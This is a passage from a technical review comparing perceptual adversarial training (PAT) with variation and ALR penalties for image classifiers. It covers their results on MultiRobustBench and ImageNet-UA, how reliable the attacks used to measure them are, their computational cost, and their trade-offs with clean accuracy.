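$$\sqrt{2\times 0.4\times(1-\cos 45^\circ)}\approx 0.48.$$

PAT's training bound on ImageNet-100 is 0.25, so this image lies far outside it even if the activations in later layers don't change. To stay within the bound, a recolouring could rotate the first layer's activations by at most 23 degrees, or by 10 degrees if all five AlexNet layers changed equally. The CIFAR-10 bound of 1 raises the limit for equal changes in all five layers to 41 degrees, so it allows many more recolourings.

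These angles are only illustrative. Laidlaw and colleagues measured LPIPS distances for ReColorAdv, but not for colourization or texture transfer. Some large colour changes may have a small LPIPS distance. Darkening a region, for example, could weaken all its activations by a similar factor, and the normalization would remove most of that change. Texture transfer probably produces a larger distance than darkening, because it changes which patterns appear at each position.

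Even a recolouring inside the bound is unlikely to appear in training. Fast-LPA takes ten steps along the gradient, and nothing in the method makes pixels of the same colour change in the same way. A mixture of small local changes can usually raise the loss faster. PAT models therefore probably resist ReColorAdv because training made them less sensitive to small changes in general, and this may not extend to a recolouring several times as large.

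A trainer could widen the perceptual bound to prepare for large colour changes, but raising it from 0.5 to 1 on CIFAR-10 lowered clean accuracy from 86.6% to 71.6%. Training directly on ReColorAdv at double the bound kept clean accuracy at 92.0% but gave a union accuracy of zero.

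## Benchmarks with many attacks, and how far the measurements can be trusted

The experiments that showed PAT's advantage used four or five attacks besides its own, each at a single bound. Laidlaw and colleagues also took some of those attacks into account when choosing their training bounds. The defences might rank differently under other attacks, or under the same attacks at other strengths. Two benchmarks with many more attacks make it possible to check this.

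### MultiRobustBench

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 published CIFAR-10 models on nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each, or 180 attacks in all. The nine are L1, L2 and L-infinity noise, two versions of the JPEG attack, StAdv, the elastic attack, ReColorAdv and an LPIPS-bounded attack. For the LPIPS-bounded attack, an image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under both PPGD and LPA.

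The 16 models include one trained with AlexNet-bounded PAT with a bound of 1, one with manifold regularization and three with VR, one of which is PAT-VR. The other eleven were trained on pixel noise. Three of the benchmark's six authors, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, developed VR, so the benchmark isn't an independent test of that method. But the models are public, so anyone can repeat the measurements.

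Strong attacks lower every model's accuracy, so a plain average mixes the quality of a defence with the difficulty of the attack. The benchmark corrects for this with a competitiveness ratio. For an attack $P$,

$$\mathrm{CR}(P)=100\times\frac{\text{the model's accuracy under }P}{\text{accuracy under }P\text{ of networks trained on }P}.$$

The ratio's denominator is the mean accuracy of three ResNet-18s. As an example, we can calculate ratios from Laidlaw and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, using their StAdv-trained network as the reference. That network had 53.9% accuracy under StAdv. The L-infinity-trained network had 4.8%, so its ratio is 100 × 4.8/53.9, or 8.9. AlexNet-bounded PAT had 64.5%, for a ratio of 120. Ratios can exceed 100 because training on an attack doesn't always give the best defence against it.

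The benchmark has two rankings. One averages the ratio over all 180 attacks and the clean images, and the other takes each model's lowest ratio. Their top three places go to entirely different models:

| Ranking | Training | Clean accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, 1st | L1, L2 and L-infinity with learned noise, extra data | 88.9 | 67.76 |
| Average, 2nd | L2, a million synthetic images | 91.8 | 65.44 |
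| Average, 3rd | L1, L2 and L-infinity with learned noise | 81.5 | 63.54 |
| Worst case, 1st | PAT-VR | 72.5 | 3.30 |
| Worst case, 2nd | PAT | 71.6 | 3.04 |
| Worst case, 3rd | Manifold regularization | 72.1 | 2.47 |

The learned-noise method picks one of its three attacks at random for each training image. It also trains a second network to generate noise, and penalizes differences between the classifier's predictions on the clean, attacked and noisy versions of the image. This penalty is conceptually similar to VR.

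PAT-VR, PAT and manifold regularization take fourth to sixth place in the average ranking, with PAT sixth. The choice of attacks partly explains why they aren't higher. Three of the nine kinds of attack are the noise attacks used to train the leading models, or close variants of them. Two more are JPEG attacks, against which L2 training did as well as PAT on ImageNet-100. Only the other four (StAdv, the elastic attack, ReColorAdv and the LPIPS attack) test what a perceptual bound is supposed to add. The three leading models are also WideResNets, two of them trained with additional images, while the PAT models are ResNet-50s. Because of these differences in architecture and data, the ranking can't isolate the effect of the training attack.

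PAT-VR and PAT lead the worst-case ranking, but their scores are very low. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so a program that answered "dog" for every picture would be right 10% of the time under any attack. Since the reference accuracy can't exceed 100%, the program's ratio would be at least 10, which is three times the winning score. As Dai and colleagues conclude, every model does worse than random guessing on at least one attack.

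The gap between PAT-VR and PAT is also tiny. If the reference networks had 50% accuracy on the deciding attack, a difference of 0.26 in the ratio would be 13 images out of 10,000, which is weak evidence that VR improves PAT's worst case. Both perceptual models beat all the models trained on pixel noise. This is somewhat more informative, but it doesn't mean that either would be safe against an attacker free to choose among the 180 attacks.

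### The stability constant

A second measure, the stability constant, captures how abruptly a model's accuracy changes between two attacks of similar difficulty. The difficulty $s(P)$ is the error rate of the reference networks under attack $P$. The constant is

$$\mathrm{SC}=\max_{P_1,\,P_2}\frac{|\mathrm{acc}(P_1)-\mathrm{acc}(P_2)|}{|s(P_1)-s(P_2)|},$$

where $P_1$ must lie within the model's training bound, $P_2$ can be any attack in the benchmark, and their difficulties may differ by at most three percentage points. Suppose the reference error is 40% under a known attack and 42% under an unseen one, and the model's accuracy falls from 50% to 20%. That pair gives 30/2 = 15.

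The published values are far larger, at 5,823 for PAT and 4,947 for PAT-VR. PAT's accuracy is at most 71.6%, so the numerator, which is the difference in its accuracy between two attacks, can't exceed 71.6 points. A constant of 5,823 then requires a denominator of no more than 0.012 points, or about one test image in 10,000. The constant depends on a near-exact tie between two attacks, and retraining the reference networks would probably produce a different tie and a very different number.

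Comparisons across training attacks are also unfair. All 20 LPIPS strengths in the benchmark lie within PAT's training bound, but only four of the L2 strengths lie within the bound of an L2-trained model, so PAT has many more pairs that could produce a large value. Manifold regularization has a constant of just 1.75 because it trains on no attacks, which leaves clean images as the only possible $P_1$.

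Models trained on the same attack at the same bound share the same pairs, so comparing their constants makes more sense. Adding VR lowers the constant by 15% for PAT, 18% for L2 training and 22% for L-infinity training. VR's theory predicts this drop, since VR aims to reduce the difference between known and unknown attacks. For L2 training, however, synthetic data lowered the constant more than VR did. The model trained with a million extra images has a constant of 458, about half of the 905 with VR.

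### Why elastic attacks matter

The two attacks that move pixels, StAdv and the elastic attack, are the most effective against the models in the benchmark. PAT has the best competitiveness ratio against StAdv, 50.4 averaged over the attack's 20 strengths. Against the elastic attack, the best ratio is 38.5, achieved by a WideResNet trained on L-infinity noise with synthetic data.

The elastic attack blurs its displacements, so neighbouring pixels move together. When a whole region shifts, the activations can change at every position in it, and those changes add up in the LPIPS distance, as they do when a large area is recoloured. PAT's training bound may therefore exclude many elastic images that a person would still recognize easily.

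Elastic attacks also dominate the worst-case results in experiments Dai and colleagues ran on PAT itself. They trained each version three times, with an LPIPS bound of 0.5. At that bound, an AlexNet-bounded ResNet-50 had shown little resistance even to StAdv, so the results may not hold at the larger bound used to get PAT's best scores.

One experiment trained ResNet-18s for 200 passes through the data and tested them every five passes. The average ratio generally rose during training, while the worst-case ratio fell. The fall was due to lower accuracy under elastic attacks, since the worst-case ratio for most other kinds of attack was highest at the end of training. The exception was the LPIPS attack, where performance declined after about 100 passes, which suggests that the networks had begun to overfit their training images.

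Part of the fall in worst-case accuracy occurs because the network starts out guessing. An untrained network keeps roughly 10% accuracy even under the strongest attack. As the network learns to recognize pictures, an attacker can start to push its answers towards the wrong class, and its worst-case accuracy can drop below the level of guessing. In similar experiments with L-infinity training, most of the drop came within the first 50 passes through the training data.

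Dai and colleagues then added elastic attacks at a strength of 0.7 to PAT's training and used whichever attack caused the higher loss. The training curves barely changed. Perhaps the LPIPS attack nearly always caused the higher loss, so the network rarely trained on elastic images. Training on the average of the two losses would test this.

### Network size and synthetic data

Larger networks usually withstand a known noise attack better. With PAT, however, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 generally had higher clean accuracy and competitiveness ratios than ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. Larger networks still tended to do better in the worst case under StAdv and ReColorAdv.

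Dai and colleagues suggest that large networks overfit to the kind of attack they train on. This fits their L-infinity experiments, in which ResNet-101 had much higher clean accuracy than the small networks but a lower ratio. It fits PAT less well, because a large network that had merely specialized in LPIPS attacks should still recognize clean images, and the large PAT networks were worse at that too. They may have been harder to train with the settings used for all four sizes. Either way, Laidlaw and colleagues may have understated the average performance PAT can reach by using a ResNet-50.

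Synthetic data helped more than any change of network. Dai and colleagues added a million images from a diffusion model to the training set of a ResNet-18, and each batch held 150 real images and 350 synthetic ones. Clean accuracy rose, and the average ratio reached 69.14. They call this the best result so far, since the top entry on their leaderboard has 67.76. But they measured it with a ten-step noise attack instead of the stronger attacks used for the leaderboard, and they say the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable. A weaker attack inflates the ratio, so the lead of 1.4 might disappear under the stronger attacks.

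The extra synthetic images improved the worst case under noise, JPEG and LPIPS attacks. They didn't improve it under elastic attacks, and they made it considerably worse under StAdv and ReColorAdv, the two attacks against which PAT has its clearest advantage over noise training. Synthetic data therefore raises PAT's average partly at the expense of that advantage.

Each of these networks came from the training pass that scored highest on the test images, which makes its score slightly too high. This should affect the versions about equally.

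### ImageNet-UA

ImageNet-UA, the benchmark by Kang and colleagues, began with six attacks that a defence must not train on: L1 noise, elastic, JPEG, Fog, Snow and Gabor. It tests each at six sizes and computes

$$\mathrm{UAR}=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{the model's accuracy at }\varepsilon_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{best accuracy from adversarial training at }\varepsilon_k}.$$

The model's overall score, mUAR, is the average over the six attacks. For the denominator, Kang and colleagues trained networks on the attack at many bounds and kept the best result at each test size. This is a tougher standard than a single trained network, because training at a larger bound than the one used in the test can help considerably.

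UAR adds up the accuracies before dividing, whereas MultiRobustBench divides first and averages the results. Suppose training on an attack gives 80% accuracy at a weak setting and 20% at a strong one, and a defence gets 60% and 0% at the same settings. UAR is 100 × 60/100 = 60, while MultiRobustBench's average competitiveness ratio is (75 + 0)/2 = 37.5. MultiRobustBench penalizes a collapse under strong attacks more heavily, even where every defence has low accuracy.

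On ImageNet-100, ordinary training gave an mUAR of 14.0, compared with at most 42.3 for L-infinity training and at most 50.7 for L2 training. Increasing the L-infinity training bound from 4/255 to 32/255 raised the UAR for L-infinity attacks from 72.1 to 88.1 but reduced robustness to the other attacks, lowering mUAR from 42.3 to 31.8.

Kang and colleagues greatly enlarged the collection in a 2023 version, with Maximilian Kaufmann as first author. It has nineteen attacks, eighteen of them designed by the team, all built the same way. A function $A(x,\delta)$ produces the distorted picture from the original $x$ and hidden settings $\delta$, and the attacker adjusts the settings by projected gradient descent within an L2 or L-infinity bound. In the Wood attack, for example, the settings control the rings that the function draws over the picture.

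The test uses eight of the attacks: Wood, Glitch, JPEG, Gabor, Kaleidoscope, Pixel, Elastic and Snow. Developers may use the other eleven to tune a defence. This addresses a weakness of the original PAT experiments, because developers could choose the perceptual bound using those eleven, without using the test attacks.

The new score, UA2, is the plain average of a model's accuracy under the eight attacks at medium strength. A human study checked that images distorted at this strength keep their meaning. The distortions may still be clearly visible, so UA2 is closer to a test of the unrestricted threat model than of the perceptual one that PAT targets.

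Kang and colleagues, none of whom had worked on PAT or VR, trained ResNet-50s with PAT and PAT-VR on ImageNet-100, using the original teams' code and settings. PAT had a UA2 of 26.2 and PAT-VR 29.5, compared with 22.6 for the best network trained on pixel noise. Even PAT-VR misclassified about 70% of the attacked images. Four of the eight test attacks (Wood, Glitch, Kaleidoscope and Pixel) appeared only after Laidlaw and colleagues had designed PAT, so these results are the best independent evidence that both methods help against unseen attacks. The improvement is much smaller than in the original ImageNet-100 tests, where PAT more than doubled the union accuracy of L2 training.

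An average over eight attacks can hide a great deal, as the results for ResNet-50s trained on the full ImageNet collection show:

| Attack | Ordinary training | L-infinity training, 8/255 | L2 training, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 0.0 | 6.9 | 39.7 |
| Elastic | 4.4 | 11.8 | 11.9 |
| Wood | 6.3 | 23.9 | 19.4 |
| Glitch | 0.4 | 14.4 | 12.2 |
| Kaleidoscope | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Pixel | 0.3 | 5.2 | 9.7 |
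| Snow | 0.1 | 15.6 | 15.4 |
| Gabor | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Average (UA2) | 1.6 | 10.0 | 13.9 |

Kang and colleagues recommend L2 training as the stronger baseline because it leads L-infinity training by almost four points. That lead comes entirely from the JPEG attack. Over the other seven attacks, the L2 model averages 10.2% and the L-infinity model 10.4%. PAT leads noise training on ImageNet-100 by 3.6 points, which is about the same as the lead that JPEG alone produces here.

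Other ways of training made at least as much difference as PAT. On CIFAR-10, PixMix, which blends training pictures with other patterns, raised the UA2 of an L-infinity-trained network from 41.4 to 47.4. Kang and colleagues report 51.1 for the learned-noise method that leads MultiRobustBench's average ranking, compared with 21.4 for the best noise-trained network. The 21.4 is hard to reconcile with another result in their paper, 45.8 for ordinary L2 training on CIFAR-10. The learned-noise method's gain over that L2-trained network is about five points, compared with about thirty over the noise-trained one.

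Large networks can also do well without adversarial training. DINOv2, which learned from a large collection of unlabelled images, had the highest UA2 on the full ImageNet, 27.7. One version of ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, reached 19.2 even though its accuracy was zero under L-infinity noise of 4/255. Kang and colleagues trained PAT only on ResNet-50s, so these results don't measure how much a perceptual bound would improve a stronger starting network.

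### How reliable the perceptual attacks are

A benchmark overstates a model's robustness when its attacks miss adversarial examples. PPGD is a poor measure of absolute robustness for this reason. Changing only its projection method lowered a PAT model's accuracy from 45.2% to 28.7%, so the weaker version must have missed many adversarial examples. The stronger version also missed many, since LPA lowered the same model's accuracy to 2.4%.

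Which projection works better depends on the attack, so an evaluator can't rely on just one. When the classifier itself was used to compute the distance, LPA was weaker with Newton's method, which left the model with 53.8% accuracy, than with bisection, which left it with 39.6%. Laidlaw and colleagues report the two results separately, but counting an image as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under both would give a safer estimate.

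Self-bounded attacks have a more basic problem, because the same numerical bound allows different images for each model. If one network's activations change twice as much in response to every perturbation, the attacker can change the images only about half as much, and the network's accuracy will look better for that reason alone. For comparisons between models, an external AlexNet at least gives every attacker the same limit, although LPIPS is itself easy to manipulate.

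LPA is much stronger, but its published procedure returns only the image from its last step, projected back into the bound if necessary. The attack can therefore find a misclassified image within the bound and lose it by moving on to one that the model classifies correctly. The final projection can also turn a misclassified image into a correctly classified one. Keeping the best image found within the bound could lower the measured accuracy but not raise it.

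This hardly matters for plain PAT, because its accuracy under LPA is already so low. It matters more for PAT-VR, which kept about 30% accuracy on CIFAR-10, possibly because of gradient masking. MultiRobustBench improves on a single test by combining LPA with PPGD, but both attacks follow the model's gradients, so masking could weaken both.

### Spatial and colour attacks

StAdv and ReColorAdv have no standard suite like AutoAttack. In the experiments on PAT and VR, each is a single gradient-based search, and the number of steps ranges from the 20 that Dai and colleagues used for MultiRobustBench to the 200 that Laidlaw and colleagues report. Too short a search can greatly overstate a network's robustness, as it did for the network trained on ten-step ReColorAdv.

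The penalty on uneven changes also limits both attacks. In MultiRobustBench, its weight for StAdv is 0.0025/ε, or 0.05 at a bound of 0.05 and 0.025 at a bound of 0.1. At either bound, the attack will reject an image that fools the model if a smoother one scores better once the penalty is counted. The measured accuracy therefore applies to smooth attacks with that weight. An attack with a smaller weight might lower accuracy further within the same bound.

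MultiRobustBench saves computation by using binary search to find the weakest successful attack on each image, rather than running all 20 strengths, but this adds another possible source of error. If an attack at strength 10 fails, the search moves to stronger attacks, on the assumption that weaker ones would fail too. That assumption would hold for a perfect attack, because any perturbation allowed at one strength is also allowed at every higher strength. But a 20-step attack may fail by chance at strength 10 even though it would have succeeded at strength 7, and the image is then counted as robust at both.

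For L1, L2 and L-infinity noise, the benchmark runs two of AutoAttack's four methods, not including the one that needs no gradients. It excludes models with random outputs or zero gradients, which removes some obvious cases of gradient masking but not the subtler ones.

All these errors make models look more robust than they are, but probably not all models equally. On CIFAR-10, the L-infinity-trained network had 4.8% accuracy under StAdv and AlexNet-bounded PAT had 64.5%. A better spatial attack could lower the L-infinity-trained network's accuracy by at most 4.8 points, but PAT's by far more. PAT's accuracy would have to fall by more than nine tenths for its lead to disappear, which seems unlikely. The true lead could still be well below the measured 60 points.

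### One bound or a whole curve

The results of any attack also depend on its bound. Kang and colleagues tested an L2-trained network against elastic attacks of increasing size. The network seemed robust to small attacks, but its accuracy collapsed under larger ones. An evaluator who tested only a small bound would have concluded that L2 robustness carries over to elastic attacks.

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, measured how much the choice of test bound affects rankings for pixel noise. When they moved the bound away from the standard one, 17 CIFAR-10 defences shifted by at least five places under L2 attacks, and all ten ImageNet models shifted by at least two places under L-infinity attacks.

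Their alternative is to plot accuracy against the size of the perturbation. They use minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest change that causes an error instead of the highest loss within a fixed bound. If $d(x)$ is the smallest such change found for image $x$, with $d(x)=0$ when the model is wrong to begin with, then

$$\rho(\varepsilon)=\text{the share of images with } d(x)>\varepsilon$$

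is the model's accuracy at every bound at once. For four images with smallest changes of 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, accuracy is 75% at a bound of 0.2, 50% at 0.5 and 25% at 0.8. A defence's score then depends on the gap between its curve and the best accuracy that any model in the comparison achieves at each bound. Like the competitiveness ratio, this score is relative, so adding a better defence to the comparison can make every other one look worse.

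The same work gives a reason to treat even AutoAttack's figures as upper limits. Scionis and colleagues combined several minimum-norm attacks and tested the combination on 13 defences they had not used to build it. On 12 of the 13 under L2, and 10 under L-infinity, the combination came at least as close as AutoAttack to the lowest accuracy curve their whole pool of attacks could produce.

Their method covers L0 noise, which changes only a limited number of values, as well as L1, L2 and L-infinity noise, but it doesn't cover spatial, colour or perceptual attacks. For those attacks, MultiRobustBench comes closest to a full curve by testing 20 strengths, though its StAdv and ReColorAdv curves still depend on the 20-step searches.

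## What the methods cost in computation and clean accuracy

### Passes through the network

Most of the computation in adversarial training goes into the attack. A forward pass runs a batch of images through a network, and a backward pass computes gradients. Ten steps of ordinary projected gradient descent (PGD) take ten of each. Fast-LPA, the attack that PAT trains on, needs more because every step includes a trial move to measure LPIPS distance. Formulas from Laidlaw and colleagues give these counts for ten steps:

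| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 10 | 10 |
| Fast-LPA, self-bounded | 21 | 11 |
| Fast-LPA, AlexNet-bounded | 31 | 21 |
| LPA, AlexNet-bounded, five rounds | 162 | 112 |
| PPGD, AlexNet-bounded | 200 | 200 |

The last two rows, which assume projection by bisection, show why PAT required an attack that takes less computation. Full LPA would need more than five times as many passes as Fast-LPA. The backward counts for Fast-LPA are probably one too high, because the published algorithm computes one gradient per step and Laidlaw and colleagues write that Fast-LPA needs no more backward passes than PGD.

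The AlexNet-bounded version may be faster than the self-bounded version, even though it uses more passes. Only ten of its forward and ten of its backward passes go through the ResNet-50 classifier, the same as in ordinary adversarial training. The rest go through AlexNet, which needs far less computation. In the self-bounded version, every pass goes through the ResNet-50.

Laidlaw and colleagues call PAT "nearly as fast" as adversarial training. If a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, a common rule of thumb, self-bounded PAT needs about 40% more computation per batch when it attacks every image. PAT normally skips images that the classifier gets wrong. If it attacks 80% of a batch, the extra computation falls to about 16%, including the pass that checks which images are classified correctly. But ordinary adversarial training could skip those images too,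 so this saving isn't an advantage of the perceptual bound.

### Training times

Self-bounded PAT took about 12 hours on CIFAR-10 with one Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti, a graphics card from 2018. On ImageNet-100 it took about five days on four cards, or 40 times as much computing time. Laidlaw and colleagues give no time for ordinary adversarial training of the same network. They report that PAT took a quarter as long as training on four attacks at once, and that training on four attacks takes four times as long as training on one. Together, these figures imply that PAT takes about as long as training on one attack.

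Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues found a larger increase in training time when training on several attacks. With a WideResNet on CIFAR-10, L2 training took 8.7 hours, while training on L2, StAdv, L-infinity and ReColorAdv together took six to seven times as long. Part of the difference comes from spatial attacks such as StAdv. Ten passes of fine-tuning took 2.8 hours with StAdv, compared with 1.6 hours with L-infinity noise.

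| Training on four attacks | Clean | Union | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum strategy | 84.3 | 37.4 | 61.1 |
| Average strategy | 87.8 | 30.4 | 51.6 |
| Random strategy | 86.3 | 30.8 | 13.2 |
| One attack after another, with ALR | 87.6 | 34.9 | 26.9 |

The random strategy, which picks one attack per batch, did far better here than in the PAT experiments, where its union accuracy was 0.7%. The easier L2 bound, 0.5 instead of 1, can't fully explain the difference, because accuracy under StAdv was 47.8% here and 1.2% there with the same StAdv bound. A defender who knows the likely attacks may therefore have an alternative to PAT that needs little computation.

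### The overhead of the penalties

Variation regularization (VR) can triple the computation needed for adversarial training, according to Dai and colleagues. Ordinary adversarial training takes 11 forward and 11 backward passes, ten of each for the attack and one of each for the update. VR perturbs two more images for ten steps each, then includes both in the update, which raises the total to 33 of each. PAT-VR also perturbs two extra images, so it should take about three times as much computation as PAT.

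Dai and colleagues tried to reduce this computation by using a single step for both the attack and the penalty. By the same count, single-step VR takes about half as many passes as ordinary ten-step training. After L2 training on CIFAR-10 with single-step VR, their ResNet-18 reached 10.1% union accuracy, compared with 11.8% for ten-step VR and 0.3% for ten-step training without VR. Its clean accuracy was 86.9%, compared with 85.2% for ten-step VR.

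The shortcut failed for L-infinity training because adversarial training with a single L-infinity step performs poorly on its own. Only the attack needs several steps, however. When Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues later kept the ten-step attack and shortened only the penalty, accuracy under L-infinity noise was 51.5% with VR and 51.0% without it, and union accuracy rose from 1.3% to 5.1% over twelve attacks (L2, L-infinity, StAdv, ReColorAdv and the eight ImageNet-UA distortions).

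Adversarial ℓ2 regularization (ALR) used the same single-step approach, which should add about three passes of each kind to the usual 11, an increase of 27%. The measured overhead is less clear, because one table gives 8.7 hours for L2 training and 17.2 with ALR, while another gives 8.4 and 11.2 for what appear to be the same models, with identical accuracies. These times also cover training only up to each model's best epoch (an epoch is one full pass through the training data), so a model that peaks later looks slower even if each epoch takes the same time.

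The fine-tuning times avoid that problem because they cover a fixed ten epochs. ALR increased the time by 27% to 55% in five of six CIFAR-10 comparisons that fine-tuned on one new attack. In the sixth, the run with ALR was 22% faster. ALR can't be the reason for that, so something else, such as the load on the machines, must have affected the timings. ALR's overhead is most plausibly between a quarter and a half.

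The penalties based on random noise should add less than a fifth to the usual computation, because they need only one extra copy of each image.

### Clean accuracy with PAT

In Laidlaw and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 misclassifies 5.2% of unaltered pictures. L-infinity training raises the error rate to 13.2%, self-bounded PAT to 17.6% and AlexNet-bounded PAT to 28.4%. A user who rarely faces an attacker would still get these higher error rates on unaltered pictures.

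On ImageNet-100, AlexNet-bounded PAT has about the same clean accuracy as L2 training (75.7% and 75.3%), while L-infinity training reaches 81.7%. Self-bounded PAT has the lowest clean accuracy, 72.6%, although on the other dataset it is more accurate than AlexNet-bounded PAT. On each dataset, the version of PAT with the larger effective bound has the lower clean accuracy, so the size of the bound probably matters more than which network measures the distance.

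### Moving along the trade-off

A larger bound lets the attacker push a picture of a cat further towards pictures of dogs. To keep its answer stable, the classifier has to rely less on features that the attacker can change, even if they help to tell cats from dogs in unaltered pictures. On CIFAR-10, raising the AlexNet bound from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers clean accuracy by 6.6 points, and raising it to 1 lowers clean accuracy by another 8.4 points. In the self-bounded version, lowering the bound from 0.5 to 0.4 raises clean accuracy from 82.4% to 84.1%, but the classifier loses most of its union accuracy.

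Attacking every training image, instead of only those the classifier gets right, has a similar effect. It brings the clean and union accuracies of self-bounded PAT close to those of AlexNet-bounded PAT with a bound of 1.

Laidlaw and colleagues write that on each dataset, at least one PAT model has both higher clean accuracy and higher robust accuracy than adversarial training. On ImageNet-100, AlexNet-bounded PAT beats L2 training by 0.4 points in clean accuracy and 13 points in union accuracy. L-infinity training has higher clean accuracy than either, but almost no union accuracy.

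The claim is weaker on CIFAR-10, as these results show. The PAT-VR model comes from Dai and colleagues.

| CIFAR-10 training | Clean | Union |
|---|---|---|
| All four attacks, average | 86.8 | 14.7 |
| PAT-VR, AlexNet bound 0.5 | 85.1 | 24.9 |
| PAT, self-bounded, constant penalty | 85.1 | 8.1 |
| L2 | 85.0 | 4.0 |
| All four attacks, maximum | 84.0 | 21.4 |
| PAT, self-bounded | 82.4 | 21.9 |
| PAT, AlexNet bound 0.7 | 80.0 | 16.7 |
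| PAT, self-bounded, every image attacked | 74.5 | 26.8 |
| PAT, AlexNet bound 1 | 71.6 | 27.8 |

One PAT model, trained with a constant penalty in Fast-LPA, beats L2 training on union accuracy and, by only 0.1 points, on clean accuracy. None of the PAT models in Laidlaw and colleagues' tables beats either the average or the maximum strategy on both measures. Standard self-bounded PAT has union accuracy half a point higher than the maximum strategy, but its clean accuracy is 1.6 points lower. So on CIFAR-10, the claim holds when PAT is compared with training on a single attack, but not when it is compared with training on all four.

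With a VR weight of 0.1, PAT-VR beats the maximum strategy by 1.1 points of clean accuracy and 3.5 points of union accuracy, without training on any of the four attacks. Compared with plain PAT at a bound of 1, its union accuracy is three points lower, but its clean accuracy is 13.5 points higher. This is the best compromise in the table, but it comes from a single model, the same one that produced PAT-VR's high score against ReColorAdv, and halving the VR weight cut union accuracy to 3.7%.

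### What the penalties add to the loss

When Dai and colleagues added VR to L-infinity training on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 82.8% to 72.9% for a ResNet-18. The average drop over three training runs was similar, from 83.0% to 74.2%. Adding VR to L2 training reduced clean accuracy much less, from 88.5% to 85.2%. Dai and colleagues suggest that VR makes the boundaries between classes smoother, which may stop the network from fitting some images.

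Those figures are for the strongest penalty they tried. Milder penalties gave a better trade-off between clean and union accuracy in a larger network, a WideResNet trained on L-infinity noise. Union accuracy here includes L-infinity noise of 12/255, a harder test than in the PAT experiments.

| VR weight | Clean | L-infinity, 8/255 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.9 | 49.9 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 84.8 | 50.4 | 3.4 |
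| 0.3 | 83.5 | 51.2 | 9.8 |
| 0.5 | 80.4 | 51.2 | 12.1 |
| 0.7 | 72.7 | 49.9 | 14.7 |

Increasing the weight from 0 to 0.3 lowers clean accuracy by 2.5 points and raises union accuracy by almost nine. Increasing it from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers clean accuracy by nearly eight points and raises union accuracy by less than three.

The tradeoff between clean and union accuracy also depends on the training method VR is combined with. A ResNet-18 trained with TRADES and VR reached 79.1% clean accuracy and 11.8% union accuracy. VR with standard adversarial training had about the same clean accuracy but only 8.3% union accuracy.

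Dai and colleagues conclude that adding VR to PAT generally doesn't reduce clean accuracy. Clean accuracy rose by about a point at an AlexNet bound of 1 and fell by 1.5 points at a bound of 0.5. But they used a VR weight of at most 0.1 with PAT. At a weight of 0.1, VR lowered clean accuracy by only 1.2 points on average in L-infinity training of a ResNet-18. The small weights may therefore explain much of the contrast between PAT and ordinary adversarial training, though equal weights needn't mean equally strong penalties under different threat models.

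ALR reduced clean accuracy even less on CIFAR-10. When Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues added it to L2 training, clean accuracy fell by 1.7 points, while union accuracy over four attacks rose from 1.2% to 31.3%. Applying the penalty to the features before the last layer reduced clean accuracy by 7.5 points and raised union accuracy only to 20.2%. After they fine-tuned on the other three attacks in turn, the network with ALR on its class scores had 87.6% clean accuracy, compared with 86.6% for the network without ALR.

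The noise penalties take less computation but reduce clean accuracy more. The table compares them with single-step VR and ALR on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then union accuracy over twelve attacks.

| Penalty | L2 training | L-infinity training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1 / 0.1 | 85.5 / 1.3 |
| VR | 90.0 / 5.4 | 82.6 / 5.1 |
| ALR | 89.6 / 5.9 | 83.2 / 5.5 |
| Uniform noise | 88.3 / 6.2 | 78.0 / 8.4 |
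| Gaussian noise | 86.9 / 4.2 | 80.7 / 6.3 |

With L2 training, ALR has nearly the same union accuracy as uniform noise, and its clean accuracy is 1.2 points higher. With L-infinity training, uniform noise has the highest union accuracy but lowers clean accuracy by 7.5 points, three times as much as ALR does.

### Larger datasets and networks

Laidlaw and colleagues trained only ResNet-50s, and their largest dataset was ImageNet-100. The papers that introduced VR and ALR used the two CIFAR datasets and ImageNette in their experiments. The full ImageNet has about ten times as many training images as ImageNet-100. Training on it with self-bounded PAT, using the same recipe and type of GPU, would take about 200 days on one GPU, and VR could triple that. Newer hardware would shorten the time considerably, so computation alone doesn't rule out a larger experiment.

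The effect on clean accuracy is harder to predict. With VR, a larger network seems to lose less clean accuracy for similar robustness. At a weight of 0.5, the WideResNet lost 5.5 points of clean accuracy and reached 12.1% union accuracy, while the ResNet-18 lost nearly nine points and reached 13.4% on average. With PAT, however, smaller ResNets generally had higher clean accuracy than larger ones in the MultiRobustBench experiments.

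VR and ALR may work less well on datasets with many classes. On CIFAR-100, VR lowered the clean accuracy of an L2-trained ResNet-18 from 60.9% to 51.5% and raised union accuracy only from 0.4% to 3.1%. ALR lowered the clean accuracy of an L2-trained WideResNet on the same dataset by 4.2 points and raised union accuracy from 2.3% to 4.4%. On ImageNette, which has ten classes, ALR lowered clean accuracy by half a point and raised union accuracy from 3.2% to 18.0%. CIFAR-100 also has only 500 training images per class, a tenth as many as CIFAR-10, which may be part of the reason for the weaker results.

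All the classifiers in these experiments were convolutional networks, which build their output from small neighbourhoods of pixels. Vision transformers instead divide an image into patches and compare every patch with every other. AlexNet-bounded PAT could train a vision transformer without changing the distance, but self-bounded PAT would need a new choice of layers and a new bound.
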